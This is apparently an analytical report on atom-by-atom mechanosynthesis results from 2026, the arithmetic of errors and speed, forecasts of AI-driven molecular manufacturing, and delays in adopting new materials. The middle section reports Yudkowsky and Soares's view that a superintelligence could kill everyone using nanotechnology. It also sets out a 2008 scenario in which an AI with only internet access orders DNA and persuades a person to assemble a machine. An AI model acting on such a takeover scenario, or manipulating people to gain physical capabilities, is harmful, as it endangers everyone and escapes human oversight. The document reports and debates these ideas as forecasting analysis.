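Multiplying these rates gives about a 70% chance of completing all four transfers without a mistake, not counting any problems in preparing the reactive sites. Of the 24 failures, nine happened because the tool took a hydrogen atom from a nearby site instead of delivering its carbon, and eleven were one-off results that the team couldn't explain.

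### How much depends on the surface and the tool

The hydrogen covering made a large difference. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports that on bare silicon, the same molecule left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. In many of the other attempts, the tool pulled a silicon atom out of the surface.

Simple calculations wouldn't have predicted either rate. The two CBN papers estimate that the carbon–germanium bond is stronger than the competing carbon–silicon bond by 0.03 and 0.06 eV. If these estimates are right, the carbon should tend to stay on the tool. But the difference is about the size of the errors in good DFT calculations, or smaller, and in the experiments on hydrogen-covered silicon the carbon nearly always left the tool. The carbon does transfer in a fuller simulation by Cowie and colleagues, but that simulation covers only one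 of several ways the molecule's legs can attach.

A redesigned tool was more predictable. Blue and colleagues replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the two-carbon unit more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 K and all 100 at 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, though 163 successes in a row are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2%. The team used it to cut an L-shaped pattern by removing about ten silicon atoms. Once, when a stray silicon atom stayed on the surface, another tool picked it up. This seems to be the first mistake that the company has reported correcting in its published work.

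### Can the results be trusted?

All of these results come from a company that wants to sell the technology. CBN has filed patents on the method, and its funding comes from the Canadian Bank Note Company and a Canadian government innovation fund. The data behind the June 2026 paper by Blue and colleagues are not public, though academics can request them.

The papers are preprints, and it's unclear whether a journal has accepted any of them. A 2026 conference abstract by Blue, Ahmed and colleagues, *Mechanosynthetic, atom-by-atom fabrication based on inverted-mode scanning tunneling microscopy and molecular tools*, lists the first two as submitted for peer review. Future Timeline (2026) noted in June that the paper on placing carbon had not yet been peer reviewed. Later that month, a CBN speaker called the inverted-mode method "recently published work" in the summary of his talk, *Enabling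 Atomically Precise Fabrication Through Inverted Mode STM* (Thanabalasingam, 2026), but he may have meant the preprint.

No outside laboratory appears to have repeated the experiments. Cowie and colleagues cite "independent synthesis" of the same two-carbon structure as support, but this refers to *Electron-Induced Formation of C₂ on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene* (2026) by MacLean, Savoie and colleagues, who are also at CBN. They made the structure by a different route, which helps confirm its identity but doesn't provide confirmation from outside the company. The longest outside comment is the article from Biostasis, whose readers hope that molecular machines will one day repair frozen bodies, but the article says that the experiments don't amount to a molecular assembler.

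There are still good reasons to take the results seriously. The papers report failures as well as successes, and they describe the equipment in enough detail for a well-funded group to copy it. The basic claim also has a precedent, since Japanese researchers used mechanical contact in 2003 to remove single silicon atoms from a surface and put them back. It is less certain that the team has identified its products correctly. An STM image doesn't show directly which elements are present or how they are bonded, so the team compares its images with simulated ones. The simulated image of the four-carbon chain contains a dark line that the real one lacks, and the team attributes the difference to limited resolution. A second laboratory with an AFM could probably settle what the products are.

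If the results hold up, Smalley was right that sticky fingers are a real problem but wrong to treat them as a general barrier. The same tool released its carbon 93% of the time on one silicon surface and 54% of the time on another. Moriarty's objections have fared better, since CBN had to replace both the diamond and the ordinary microscope tip that caused his team so much trouble. The National Research Council's questions about errors and speed are still open, but there are now some initial figures to work from.

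### How errors add up

A factory would need long sequences of operations, and small failure rates compound quickly. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and a single failure spoils the product, then *n* steps succeed with probability *pⁿ*. At 93% per step, nine steps succeed about 52% of the time, and ten succeed less than half the time. The nine-unit X is therefore close to the largest pattern the team could expect to complete on the first try. A sequence of 100 steps would succeed about 0.07% of the time.

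Checking and repairing each step would help a lot. Suppose the microscope catches 99% of failures, and the operators can always undo a failure they catch and try again. They would need only about 7% more attempts. The last column of the table shows the chance that no failure goes undetected.

| Steps | No correction | 99% of failures caught and repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 52% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.07% | 93% |
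| 1,000 | Effectively zero | 47% |
| 10,000 | Effectively zero | 0.05% |

Even a 93% success rate would be too low for building a machine. A tiny robotic arm of four million carbon atoms, built two atoms at a time, would take two million placements and contain about 140,000 mistakes. For half of such arms to be perfect, there could be at most about one uncorrected mistake in every three million placements.

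A factory could work with lower accuracy if it built its products from small pieces. If each piece takes 100 steps and the chance of an uncorrected error is one in a thousand per step, about 90% of the pieces will be free of errors. The factory could discard the rest cheaply if it could identify them. Some designs could also tolerate a few misplaced atoms.

Repair needs its own tools, however. If a tool removes a hydrogen atom from the wrong place, the repair is to put one back. Canadian researchers did this on silicon with a microscope tip in 2017, but CBN hasn't yet reported doing it as part of a build. Removing a misplaced carbon pair would take another reaction. In a solid object, the machine would also have to detect each mistake before the next layer of atoms covered it.

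### How long a microgram would take

Speed is an even larger problem than accuracy. Two carbon atoms weigh about 4 × 10⁻²³ grams, so a microgram of carbon, roughly the weight of a small speck of dust, contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ pairs. A device that placed one pair a second, without mistakes or breaks, would need about 800 million years to make it. CBN's procedure must be considerably slower, since the team takes a new image after every approach. Drexler envisaged devices that would work about a million times faster than one pair a second, but one such device would still need about 800 years.

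Making a microgram in a day would take about 290 billion devices working at once, each placing one pair a second. Building many sharp points is fairly easy. For one test, CBN's engineers etched an array of silicon pyramids about 4 micrometres apart, close enough to fit about 62,500 on a square millimetre. If each of those 62,500 could place one pair a second, together they would take about 13,000 years to make a microgram.

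But the pyramids in such an array all move together, while the molecules below them land at random. Each pyramid would need to be able to move separately by less than the width of an atom, or chemists would have to arrange the molecules in a grid that matched the array. The array would also need a fresh molecule for every placement. A factory would have to reload its tools instead of using each one once, and the Nanofactory Collaboration has worked out reactions for reloading them only on a computer.

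Drexler's answer to the shortage of devices is factories that build factories. Suppose a device consists of four million carbon atoms and can build a complete copy of itself, placing one pair of atoms a second. Each copy would take 23 days, and 38 doublings would turn one device into about 275 billion in less than two and a half years. But the first device would have to make every part of itself, including whatever moves and controls it, and CBN's longest carbon chain so far has four atoms.

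Accuracy and speed also conflict. An STM builds an image point by point, which is too slow for a device performing a million operations a second to take an image after each one. The device would need reactions so reliable that they rarely required checking, or a much quicker test of whether a transfer had worked. CBN's molecules may provide a basis for such a test, because a tool that has transferred its carbon produces a visibly different image from one that hasn't. If a single reading of the current could detect the same difference, the machine could check its tool after each placement and take full images only in doubtful cases.

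## Could AI develop molecular manufacturing in years rather than decades?

In 2023 titotal guessed that molecular manufacturing was at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if it ever happens. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a superintelligence could probably work it out quickly. The two forecasts don't strictly conflict, because only the second assumes an AI far smarter than any person. But the forecasters would still disagree if they started from the same assumptions, mostly about how many experiments the work needs and how long they would take.

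### What living cells show

Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that Soares now leads. They warn that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and they think it could use nanotechnology, among other means, to do so. They give their reasons in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

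The argument starts with living cells. Algae are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and they can double in number in less than a day. Like all cells, they contain ribosomes, molecular machines that read genetic instructions and link amino acids into whatever protein the instructions specify. Proteins can then produce other materials, such as bone and wood. Tiny factories that copy themselves and follow instructions must therefore be physically possible.

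Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that far better designs exist and that natural selection couldn't reach them. A mutation usually spreads only if it is useful by itself, and even one that raises reproductive success by 3% takes an average of 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. If a new feature needs five genes and each occurs in 10% of the population, only one individual in 100,000 has all five, whereas an engineer can change five parts at once.

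Engineers can also use materials stronger than protein. The attractions that hold a folded protein in shape are at most about a tenth as strong as the bonds in diamond. These weak attractions made proteins easier to evolve, since a small change is less likely to ruin one, but they make proteins soft. In 1998 Robert Freitas produced a theoretical design for an artificial red blood cell, essentially a diamond or sapphire pressure tank a thousandth of a millimetre across. He calculated that it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this design might not work, but they point out that an inventor needs only one success, even after a thousand failures.

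They suggest that a superintelligence could start with ribosomes. It would design proteins that act as simple tools, then use those tools to make smaller and stronger ones. They see this as mainly a problem of thinking, and don't expect the testing to take very long. They call this their best guess and say that their book's argument doesn't depend on it.

Cells are very good evidence that self-copying machines are possible, but they work in water, with soft parts and molecules that drift into place. One commenter on titotal's post notes that stiffness would let Drexler's machines work precisely. Without it, machines would depend on chance collisions and constant repair, much as cells do, and might be no easier to design. So cells don't show that a factory could build things out of diamond one bond at a time, or how long it would take to invent one.

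### Drexler's route through proteins

Drexler is also optimistic, but his argument doesn't depend on superintelligence. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he returns to his 1981 proposal to start with machines made of designed proteins. Designing proteins turned out to be extremely difficult, and he describes the next 40 years as disappointing. He thinks AlphaFold and generative models for proteins have now removed that obstacle.

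Drexler says a long chain of developments is still needed, from systems of many proteins through several further generations of materials and devices. He expects design to be the bottleneck again at these later stages and AI to determine the pace, but he gives no dates.

Many researchers now favour building with pieces larger than single atoms. The Foresight Institute's *Molecular Manufacturing Architectures Report* (2023) describes a workshop where most proposals used blocks a few nanometres wide. Each block would assemble itself in a liquid, and a machine would then put it in place. In one proposal, a liquid carrying one kind of block flows past a probe until a block sticks to the tip. The probe moves the block into position, holds it until it bonds, and pulls away. A new liquid then brings the next kind of block.

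This avoids the vacuum and extreme cold that CBN's experiments need, and it makes precision easier. If the sites where a block can attach are 2 nanometres apart, a tool with a stiffness of only 0.1 newtons per metre would stray halfway to the next site about once in a million times at room temperature. If the sites were 0.25 nanometres apart, the tool would have to be 64 times as stiff for the same reliability. But Foresight Institute lists basic questions that the proposals leave open, including which step would limit the speed, how a machine would detect errors, and whether the products could have moving parts.

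Drexler's claim that design will be the bottleneck is plausible for the early part of this route, because biologists can order DNA for a new protein and often have the protein to test within weeks. It is less convincing for the later generations. If five more generations are needed, making and testing them in sequence would take five years at one year each, or twenty at four years each, even if design were instant.

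### titotal's sixty years

titotal describes molecular nanotechnology as looking about 20 years away from being "20 years away". He quotes a suggestion by Moriarty that AI could help prepare microscope tips and position atoms. But he doubts that it would remove the slower parts of laboratory work. People would still have to order parts, prepare samples, maintain equipment and find out why the last experiment failed.

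He also notes that supporters of the technology have a poor forecasting record. In 1995 Drexler gave 2015 as a rough arrival date, and in 1999 Yudkowsky guessed "no later than 2010". These failures are a good reason to distrust confident dates from the same people, but they are much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could do, since none existed in 2010 or 2015. The 60-year figure is also a guess, with no calculation behind it.

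The 2026 results from CBN suggest that titotal was somewhat too pessimistic about the first steps. In 2023 Moriarty told him that nobody had assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with a scanning probe, and that routinely picking up and dropping atoms was much harder than sliding them. Less than three years later, Cowie and colleagues reported more than 300 successful transfers of carbon pairs, some of which lengthened existing chains. They describe no role for AI in the work.

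But titotal also guessed that any working nanofactory would not be made of diamond-like material, and nothing has contradicted that since. CBN worked on silicon, and the work took a large team. The companion paper by Blue and colleagues has 58 authors.

CBN's biggest carbon pattern has 18 atoms, which is far short of a robotic arm with four million. Reaching that size would take about 18 doublings, or 18 years if the largest structure doubled in size every year and four and a half if it doubled every three months. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a later design for such an arm with only 2,596 atoms, which is about seven doublings away, though it would still need something to drive and control it. Nobody has enough results yet to estimate how quickly the size will double, or whether it will keep doubling.

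### Designing with almost no experiments

In 2008 Yudkowsky described how an AI with only an internet connection might develop nanotechnology. It would learn to predict how proteins fold and design proteins that would fit together into a crude machine. It would email the DNA sequences for these proteins to companies that make such molecules to order, some within 72 hours, and persuade someone to mix the products. The resulting machine would take instructions, perhaps as sound waves, and build a better machine.

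A post on the forum LessWrong, *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, argues that this badly underestimates the difficulty. An engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time because other people have thoroughly tested every part on it. Nanomachines have no such set of tested parts, and the post argues that simulation is unlikely to make up for the lack of one. An AI would therefore probably need help from leading human-run laboratories, at least for several years.

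Yudkowsky replied that people who reasoned this way in 2008 would have concluded that even a superintelligence couldn't predict how proteins fold, and that some people told him so at the time. He had thought predicting this was the hardest step in his scenario, and had claimed only that a superintelligence could do it for specially chosen proteins that fold in predictable ways. AlphaFold 2, which is far from superintelligent, later predicted the shapes of natural proteins in general.

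This is a good answer to the claim that a system must be unpredictable if it is too complex to calculate from physics. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had already measured, whereas CBN's published success rates come from fewer than 1,000 attempts. According to the post, knowing a protein's shape also isn't enough to know everything it does.

Yudkowsky's point about choosing easy cases holds up better. CBN's first tool had two competing bonds of nearly equal strength and was unpredictable on bare silicon. The redesigned tool never released its carbon. Blue and colleagues calculated that the bond holding the carbon was about 0.3 eV stronger than the competing bond. The tool's shorter legs may also partly explain the result, but an AI could search for similarly large differences in bond strength by calculation alone.

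Wide margins don't help with effects that the designer can't calculate reliably. Suppose a machine depends on 20 facts that nobody has measured, and an AI can predict each with 90% confidence. The chance that all 20 are right is about 12%. The AI could have people build 1,000 versions, each assuming a different combination of answers, which would raise the chance that one works to about 80%. But if the machine depends on 100 such facts, the chance that any of 1,000 versions works is less than 0.1%.

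Measuring the facts separately would be much more efficient, since 100 small experiments could settle all 100 facts. An AI allowed a few hundred well-chosen experiments is therefore far better placed than one allowed none. One of Yudkowsky's defenders in the discussion leaned towards thinking that a superintelligence could succeed with no experiments of its own, but wouldn't bet on it at even odds.

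Another objection is that the published data are too inconsistent to simulate from. Laboratories use different equipment and often leave out important details, so a superintelligence might list every description of the nanoscale world that fits the papers and still not know which one is true. CBN's results support the point about missing details. Its first tool released carbon far more reliably on silicon covered with hydrogen, so a paper that omitted the hydrogen would mislead any reader, however intelligent. But when papers record such details, comparing their conflicting results helps to show which details matter, and an AI that had read all the papers could probably learn more from them than people have.

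The Wright brothers had a similar problem in 1901, when their gliders produced much less lift than they had calculated from published figures. They built a small wind tunnel, tested up to 200 model wings in about two months, and flew a powered aircraft in 1903. They needed the experiments, but could do them quickly because the models were small and cheap. How quickly an AI could develop nanomachines depends partly on whether it can find tests that are equally cheap and informative.

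### Insight, computing or experiments: which runs out first?

The most useful exchange on this question is between titotal and Daniel Kokotajlo, in the comments on titotal's post. Kokotajlo agrees that ordinary human science probably won't produce molecular manufacturing in our lifetimes, but asks whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years.

Kokotajlo begins with an extreme case, a galaxy full of superintelligences with a million years to work. Both men think they would almost certainly develop molecular manufacturing if it is possible at all. He then shrinks the resources to a solar system, a planet, and finally a million AIs with a few years. Whether those AIs would succeed depends on how many times more insight, computing and experiments the work needs than people have put into it so far, and whether the AIs could supply them.

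| Claim | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| A self-copying, general-purpose factory made of diamond-like material is possible | 80% | 0–10% |
| Something similar is possible in some material | 95% | Above 95%, but only for something "more impressive than bacteria and viruses" |
| A million superintelligences could build one within a few years | About 50% | Probably not (no figure) |

Kokotajlo says he made up his 50%, and titotal describes his answers as personal guesses by someone who isn't an experimentalist. Kokotajlo gives only about a 5% chance that we will see a powerful nanofactory made of diamond-like material. Yudkowsky broadly endorsed Kokotajlo's reply, and said he now talks about "covalently bonded" machines because the word "diamondoid" makes people focus on the lack of a known way to build diamond.

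They therefore disagree less about what is possible than about how fast the experiments could go. titotal argues that the work would go at a human pace if the AIs relied on people in laboratories, and that doing without people would first require building a specialised automated laboratory, which would probably take more than a few years. Kokotajlo answers that people could act as the AIs' hands without necessarily working at the usual human pace, and that with a whole country's help the laboratory might take less than a year, or perhaps two. titotal also doubts that a million superintelligences would exist by 2030 or cooperate with one another.

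By a rough estimate, the number of experiments would limit progress before the amount of thinking did. Suppose people have so far put 1,000 years of work into mechanosynthesis and attempted 10,000 reactions. A million AIs that each think 10,000 times as fast as a person, the minimum speed that Yudkowsky and Soares expect, would do ten billion years of thinking in one year, or ten million times the total so far. If a government built 1,000 microscopes and each attempted 20 reactions a day, they would make about 7 million attempts in a year, only about 700 times the total so far.

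Computing is harder to compare because the AIs would use much of it themselves. Extra computing also helps less than one might expect, because density functional theory (DFT) calculations become much slower as the number of atoms grows.

Kokotajlo's 50% would follow from a fairly specific belief about how many experiments are needed. Suppose laboratories can run 1,000 times as many experiments as people have done so far. If the work might need anywhere from the number done so far to a million times that number, with each factor of ten equally likely, the chance that 1,000 times is enough is 50%. If it might need up to a trillion times as many, the chance falls to 25%. No evidence yet favours one range over the other. Both figures also assume that the experiments can run in parallel. If each had to wait for the result of the last, a long series could take too many years even if the total number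 were small.

### What AI can already do, and what limits it next

AI has made the most progress in designing proteins. In 2025 Martin Pacesa and colleagues reported in *Nature* that between 10% and 100% of the proteins they tested from their design program, BindCraft, stuck to the intended target, depending on the target. Before such programs existed, researchers often had to test thousands of designs to find one that worked.

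Sticking to a target is much simpler than what Drexler's machines would have to do, which is bring reactive molecules together with a precision of about 0.1 nanometres. To keep the typical jitter that small at room temperature, the whole assembly, including its joints, needs a stiffness of about 0.4 newtons per metre. A model can generate a design that should be stiff enough, but researchers then have to make the proteins, get them to fit together and measure how much they move.

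Preparing an ordinary scanning tunneling microscope tip can take hours because operators can't predict what each attempt to reshape it will do. *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes one run in which a 5-volt pulse spoiled the tip and a second, identical pulse sharpened it.

Cheng and colleagues taught language-model agents to do this job. In two runs without further human help, agents based on two leading models produced tips that could resolve the sample's atomic lattice, one in 71 minutes and the other in 116. An agent based on a smaller model failed.

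The agents did less well when something unfamiliar went wrong. The researchers bent one tip on purpose without telling the agent, which detected strange spikes in the current but didn't identify the bent tip as the cause. A person who took over couldn't get a good image with that tip either. When the motor that moves the tip to new areas jammed, the agent guessed that the tip had moved off the crystal. In another run, the agent couldn't find a clean patch of surface and suggested replacing the tip. A person turned the sample by hand instead, and the agent finished the job 29 minutes later.

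This largely confirms titotal's warning that finding faults would stay slow, at least for now. Better models may diagnose more of them, but an agent still can't inspect a tip or turn a sample unless someone has installed a camera or a motor. CBN's method avoids much of the trouble with tips by using molecules instead.

**Moving atoms and molecules.** Researchers have also used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, to steer tips. *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* (2026) cites several of these projects, including one system that learned to slide silver atoms across a silver surface and another that learned to peel single molecules off a silver surface. Neither task involves forming a strong bond at a chosen spot. Trial and error also needs many attempts, and each of CBN's carbon transfers uses up a molecule and ends with a new image.

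**Recognising the products.** An automated system also has to identify what each reaction has made. *Physics-Grounded Simulation Enables Zero-Shot Molecular and Reaction Analysis in Scanning Tunneling Microscopy* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to do this without any real images of the molecules. Software predicted 15 likely forms of a molecule reacting on copper, and the model learned from simulated images of them. On ten real images it reached an F1 score of 0.92, meaning it missed few molecules and misidentified few. A basic version took less than an hour to train, while generating similar images with density functional theory (DFT) would have taken more than 200 hours.

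The model worked only with a short list of products. When He and colleagues trained it on every product they could list, more than 5,000, it recognised none of them. That is a problem for mechanosynthesis, because nearly half of the failures in CBN's carbon experiments were unexplained one-off results that probably no one would have listed. A laboratory would probably need a second instrument, such as an atomic force microscope, to check the surprising cases.

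AI could help a good deal with designing molecular tools, because a chemist can vary a tool's legs, the atom that holds its cargo and the cargo itself, and software can calculate bond strengths for a huge number of combinations. So far, though, the published improvements, such as CBN's redesigned tool, have come from chemists' reasoning.

But chemists then have to synthesise each new tool, which can take months for a complicated molecule. The tool also has to survive evaporation onto the silicon and land upright on all three legs. Blue and colleagues chose shorter legs partly because longer ones can attach to the surface in more ways. A program that models only the reaction at the tip could easily choose a tool that nobody can make or that usually lands on its side.

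Computers are good at the kind of search needed to find a good assembly order. Cowie and colleagues built two four-carbon chains side by side, each from two carbon pairs. If each chain's lower pair has to be placed before its upper pair, there are six possible orders. For ten chains there are about 2.4 million billion. In 2022 a group in Finland combined its atom-moving software with a planner that worked out routes for silver atoms, but sliding atoms around a flat surface is a much simpler problem than building upwards.

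The order matters because each new piece changes what happens to the next one. Placing a second carbon pair beside the first worked 97% of the time, but completing the second chain next to a finished one worked only 84% of the time. Cowie and colleagues suspect that the tool or the new chain sometimes bonds to the finished one. To choose a reliable order, a planner would need a success rate for every such arrangement, and simulations can't yet predict those rates reliably. Telling an 84% step from a 97% step usually takes about 75 attempts at each, so comparing 1,000 arrangements would take roughly 75,000 attempts.

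## What delays the use of a new material, and could AI shorten the delay?

A material that works in the laboratory is usually years away from becoming a product. Manufacturers have to learn to make it by the tonne, fit it into their factories, satisfy safety regulators and find out how long it lasts. AI could speed up much of this work, and extra funding could speed up some of the rest. Endurance tests are the hardest to shorten because they measure how a material changes over time.

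### Where "10 to 20 years" comes from

The founding document of the US Materials Genome Initiative gives 10 to 20 years as the typical time from initial research to first use. It cites no study for this general figure, though it quotes a 2008 National Research Council report that uses the same range. Slides from a White House talk on the initiative chart some slow discoveries, including Teflon and Velcro. They credit the information on materials to a 1995 article by Thomas Eagar, a professor of materials engineering at MIT, and a co-author. *Faster* names Eagar as the probable origin of a twenty-year rule and counts nine examples in his article, spread over more than a century.

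The endpoint of the twenty years has shifted. In a 2016 lecture about the article *Bringing New Materials to Market*, Eagar said the period ran from discovery to large-scale production, which can come long after first use.

Nine examples show that long delays happen but not how common they are. Some materials came into use much faster. Researchers reported neodymium-iron-boron magnets in 1984, and companies were producing them by 1986. According to NIST's *Data Driven*, General Electric used data and computer models to develop new jet-engine alloys in nine years instead of the usual 15, and the metals in Apple's watches took about two. The fast materials mostly met a need that a manufacturer already had, while many of the slow ones had no use until someone invented a suitable product.

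Plastics provide a larger sample. Musso (2005), in *Beating the System*, looked up when the 34 largest uses of seven major plastics began. On average, a use began 8.5 years after the plastic first went on sale, but about half began within six years and the slowest took 27. High-density polyethylene went into detergent bottles after one year and bin liners after 21. The slowest use was polystyrene cassettes, but that delay had little to do with polystyrene, since nobody sold audio cassettes until the 1960s. The sample includes only successful plastics, and the delays exclude the laboratory work before the first sale. Even within this sample, the delays vary so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular material.

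### Batteries and solar cells

The 20 years usually quoted for the lithium-ion battery are counted from a cell that Stanley Whittingham described in 1976. Its cathode (positive electrode) was titanium disulfide, a different material from the one in the batteries people later bought. John Goodenough's group at Oxford reported lithium cobalt oxide in 1980, Akira Yoshino paired it with a carbon electrode in 1985, and Sony began selling the batteries in 1991. Goodenough reported another cathode, lithium iron phosphate, in 1997, and it was in power tools by about 2006.

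Perovskite solar cells use a family of crystals that absorb light very well and are easy to make from solution. Dieter Weber described the best-known ones in 1978, but nobody reported using them in a solar cell until 2009. That cell turned only 3.8% of the light into electricity, and its liquid electrolyte soon dissolved the crystals. By 2024 the best cells combining perovskite with silicon converted more than 34%, and Oxford PV, a British company, shipped its first commercial panels that September. Chinese firms had started selling simpler perovskite panels a couple of years earlier.

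| Material | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium-ion battery | First cell, 1976 | Wide use, late 1990s | About 20 |
| Lithium cobalt oxide | Reported as a cathode, 1980 | First sale, 1991 | 11 |
| Lithium iron phosphate | Reported as a cathode, 1997 | Power tools, about 2006 | 9 |
| Perovskite in solar cells | Crystals described, 1978 | Oxford PV's first shipment, 2024 | 46 |
| Perovskite in solar cells | First solar cell, 2009 | Oxford PV's first shipment, 2024 | 15 |

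As with magnesium diboride, the material had been known for decades before anyone thought to try it. Researchers spent much of the 15 years after the first solar cell made from it making the cells larger and longer-lasting.

### From grams to tonnes

Chemists can't make a material in bulk just by multiplying the quantities in a lab recipe, because a reaction that stays at a steady temperature in a flask may overheat in a large reactor. A reactor ten times as wide as a flask of the same shape holds 1,000 times as much liquid but has only 100 times as much wall, so each litre has a tenth of the cooling surface. Coating can be hard to scale up too. Researchers made most of the early record perovskite solar cells by spinning a drop of solution across a piece of glass the size of a fingernail, which doesn't work for a panel two metres long.

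Better models can predict some of these effects, but someone usually has to build a pilot plant to find the rest. Scott and colleagues found that the market provides too few pilot-scale facilities. Investors have reason to hesitate, because they could each put $100 million into a materials company over ten years before learning whether its product suits the market, according to Bryce Meredig of Citrine Informatics in *From academic discovery to industrial applications*.

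**Purity and yield.** A laboratory can publish results from its best sample, but a factory has to make nearly every sample well. Suppose one battery cell in a million has a defect that could start a fire. If each car has 4,000 cells, about one car in 250 would contain a defective cell, which no manufacturer could accept. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a company has to make and check millions of cells.

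**Fit with existing factories.** Musso concludes that plastics were adopted late mainly because of technical shortcomings or because too many other companies had to change their equipment and methods, and that cost mattered much less. Lead-free solder is a more recent example. Researchers invented a suitable alloy of tin, silver and copper in 1994, but it melts at a temperature about 30 °C higher than leaded solder, so electronics companies had to adapt their production. It became the standard in 2006, when European rules restricted lead.

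Better information about manufacturing limits can save a lot of time. In one search for new lighting phosphors, a short review by a manufacturer cut twelve candidate systems to three before anyone made them. An AI given a factory's limits could screen thousands of candidates in the same way, but companies often keep such details secret.

A material that needs a scarce element may have to wait for new mines or refineries, and a mine often takes more than a decade to open. For example, the lithium chlorides that AI agents improved at Berkeley contained scandium, and the world produces only a few tens of tonnes of it a year. An AI can avoid some of this delay by leaving scarce elements out of its designs.

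**Safety approval.** Aircraft designers commonly want a strength that at least 99% of the metal exceeds, and they want to be 95% confident in that number. If engineers assume nothing about how the strength varies, they need to test 299 pieces and use the strength of the weakest, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. The pieces also have to come from many separate batches, usually at least ten, to show how much batches differ. AI could plan the tests and write the reports, but a steelmaker would still have to make the batches.

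### How long endurance tests take

| Product | Common test | Time in the laboratory | Intended life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panel | 85 °C and 85% humidity (part of the standard IEC 61215) | 1,000 hours, or six weeks | 25 years or more |
| Steel for steam turbines | Steady pull at high temperature (ISO 204) | Up to about 33,000 hours, or nearly four years | 100,000 hours or more |
| Electric-car battery | For example, 1,000 charge cycles of four hours each | 5.5 months | 8 years or more |

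The steel test measures creep, the slow stretching of hot metal under load. Designers often need to know what load the metal can carry for 100,000 hours (11.4 years), and engineers are reluctant to extrapolate beyond three times the length of their longest test. One Japanese institute kept a steel sample under load from 1969 to 2011.

The shorter tests depend on accelerated ageing. If one chemical reaction causes the damage, heating the sample speeds the damage up by a factor of

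e^((*E*/*k*)(1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂))

where *E* and *k* are again the energy barrier and Boltzmann's constant, and *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the temperatures in normal use and in the test, in kelvin. The table shows what 1,000 hours at 85 °C would represent for a product that spends its life at 25 °C.

| Energy barrier | Speed-up | Equivalent time at 25 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 eV | 26 | 3 years |
| 0.7 eV | 96 | 11 years |
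| 0.9 eV | 350 | 40 years |

The same six-week test could therefore correspond to 3 years or 40. Engineers can estimate the barrier by testing at several temperatures, but the tests at the lowest temperatures take the longest.

Accelerated ageing tests mislead when they cause different kinds of damage from normal use. Some high-chromium steels for power plants did well in short creep tests but were much weaker than expected over tens of thousands of hours, because a new compound slowly formed inside the metal and used up the tiny particles that kept it strong. Around 2010, many manufacturers put a polyamide sheet on the back of their solar panels. The sheets passed the usual tests but often cracked after several years outdoors, where heat, damp and ultraviolet light act together. Perovskites are also hard to test, because light moves ions around inside them and some of the damage reverses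 at night. A test in the dark can miss this damage, while constant light can exaggerate it.

### Predicting lifetimes from early data

Machine learning can sometimes detect ageing before it becomes obvious. In 2019 Kristen Severson, Peter Attia and colleagues reported in *Nature Energy* that they had charged and discharged 124 lithium iron phosphate cells until they wore out, which took between 150 and 2,300 cycles. Their model used data from only the first 100 cycles, when most cells had lost no noticeable capacity. It predicted each cell's lifetime from small changes in how the voltage fell during discharge, with an average error of about 9%.

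A year later the group used this kind of prediction to compare 224 ways of charging a battery quickly, with software choosing which to try next. The search took 16 days, while the group estimated that testing every option to the end would have taken more than 500. This made a task that had depended on waiting about 30 times faster.

But the model was trained on cells already tested to failure, all of one commercial type. It can shorten tests of more cells of a familiar design, but a new chemistry may fail in a way that is not in its training data. It also predicted how many charge cycles a cell would last in tests that took months, not how long it would last over years in a parked car. For damage with a known cause, more sensitive instruments and better physics could also help, though atom-by-atom simulations can't directly cover years of wear.

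### Could robots build the missing laboratories and factories?

If pilot plants and test rigs are scarce, a very large robot workforce could build more of them. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought describe how such a workforce might arise. They expect three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Next, robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories, doubling in number about once a year at first. Finally, nanotechnology allows machines to copy themselves in days or weeks. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the same stages and make a case for doubling times of a week, subject to limits on natural resources.

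The last stage assumes molecular manufacturing, which may never work. The yearly doubling has better support. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. He assumes that AI and robots can do all the work, then calculates how fast these industries together could produce copies of themselves. He finds that output would double about every year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. Today's economy grows much more slowly, partly because there would be no workers for extra factories.

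Binder expects a slower start because few of the necessary robots and machine tools exist. Electricity generation would take about four years to double for the first time. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. He thinks minerals would hardly slow growth, since mining is only about 1% of output and even large cost increases would be affordable.

Factories also take time to build. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate 6 to 9 months at best in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Humanoid robots also need precision gears for their joints, and the world now makes enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand soared at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think humanoid output could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030. They assume that people run the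 factories, so a superintelligence might do better, but it would still have to start with the existing factories and gear supply.

Binder responds to the problem of regulation by arguing that some country would permit the robots, grow rich and put pressure on the rest to follow. This is fairly convincing for factories but less so for the materials they make, because an alloy produced in a permissive country still needs approval wherever an aircraft that uses it is to fly.

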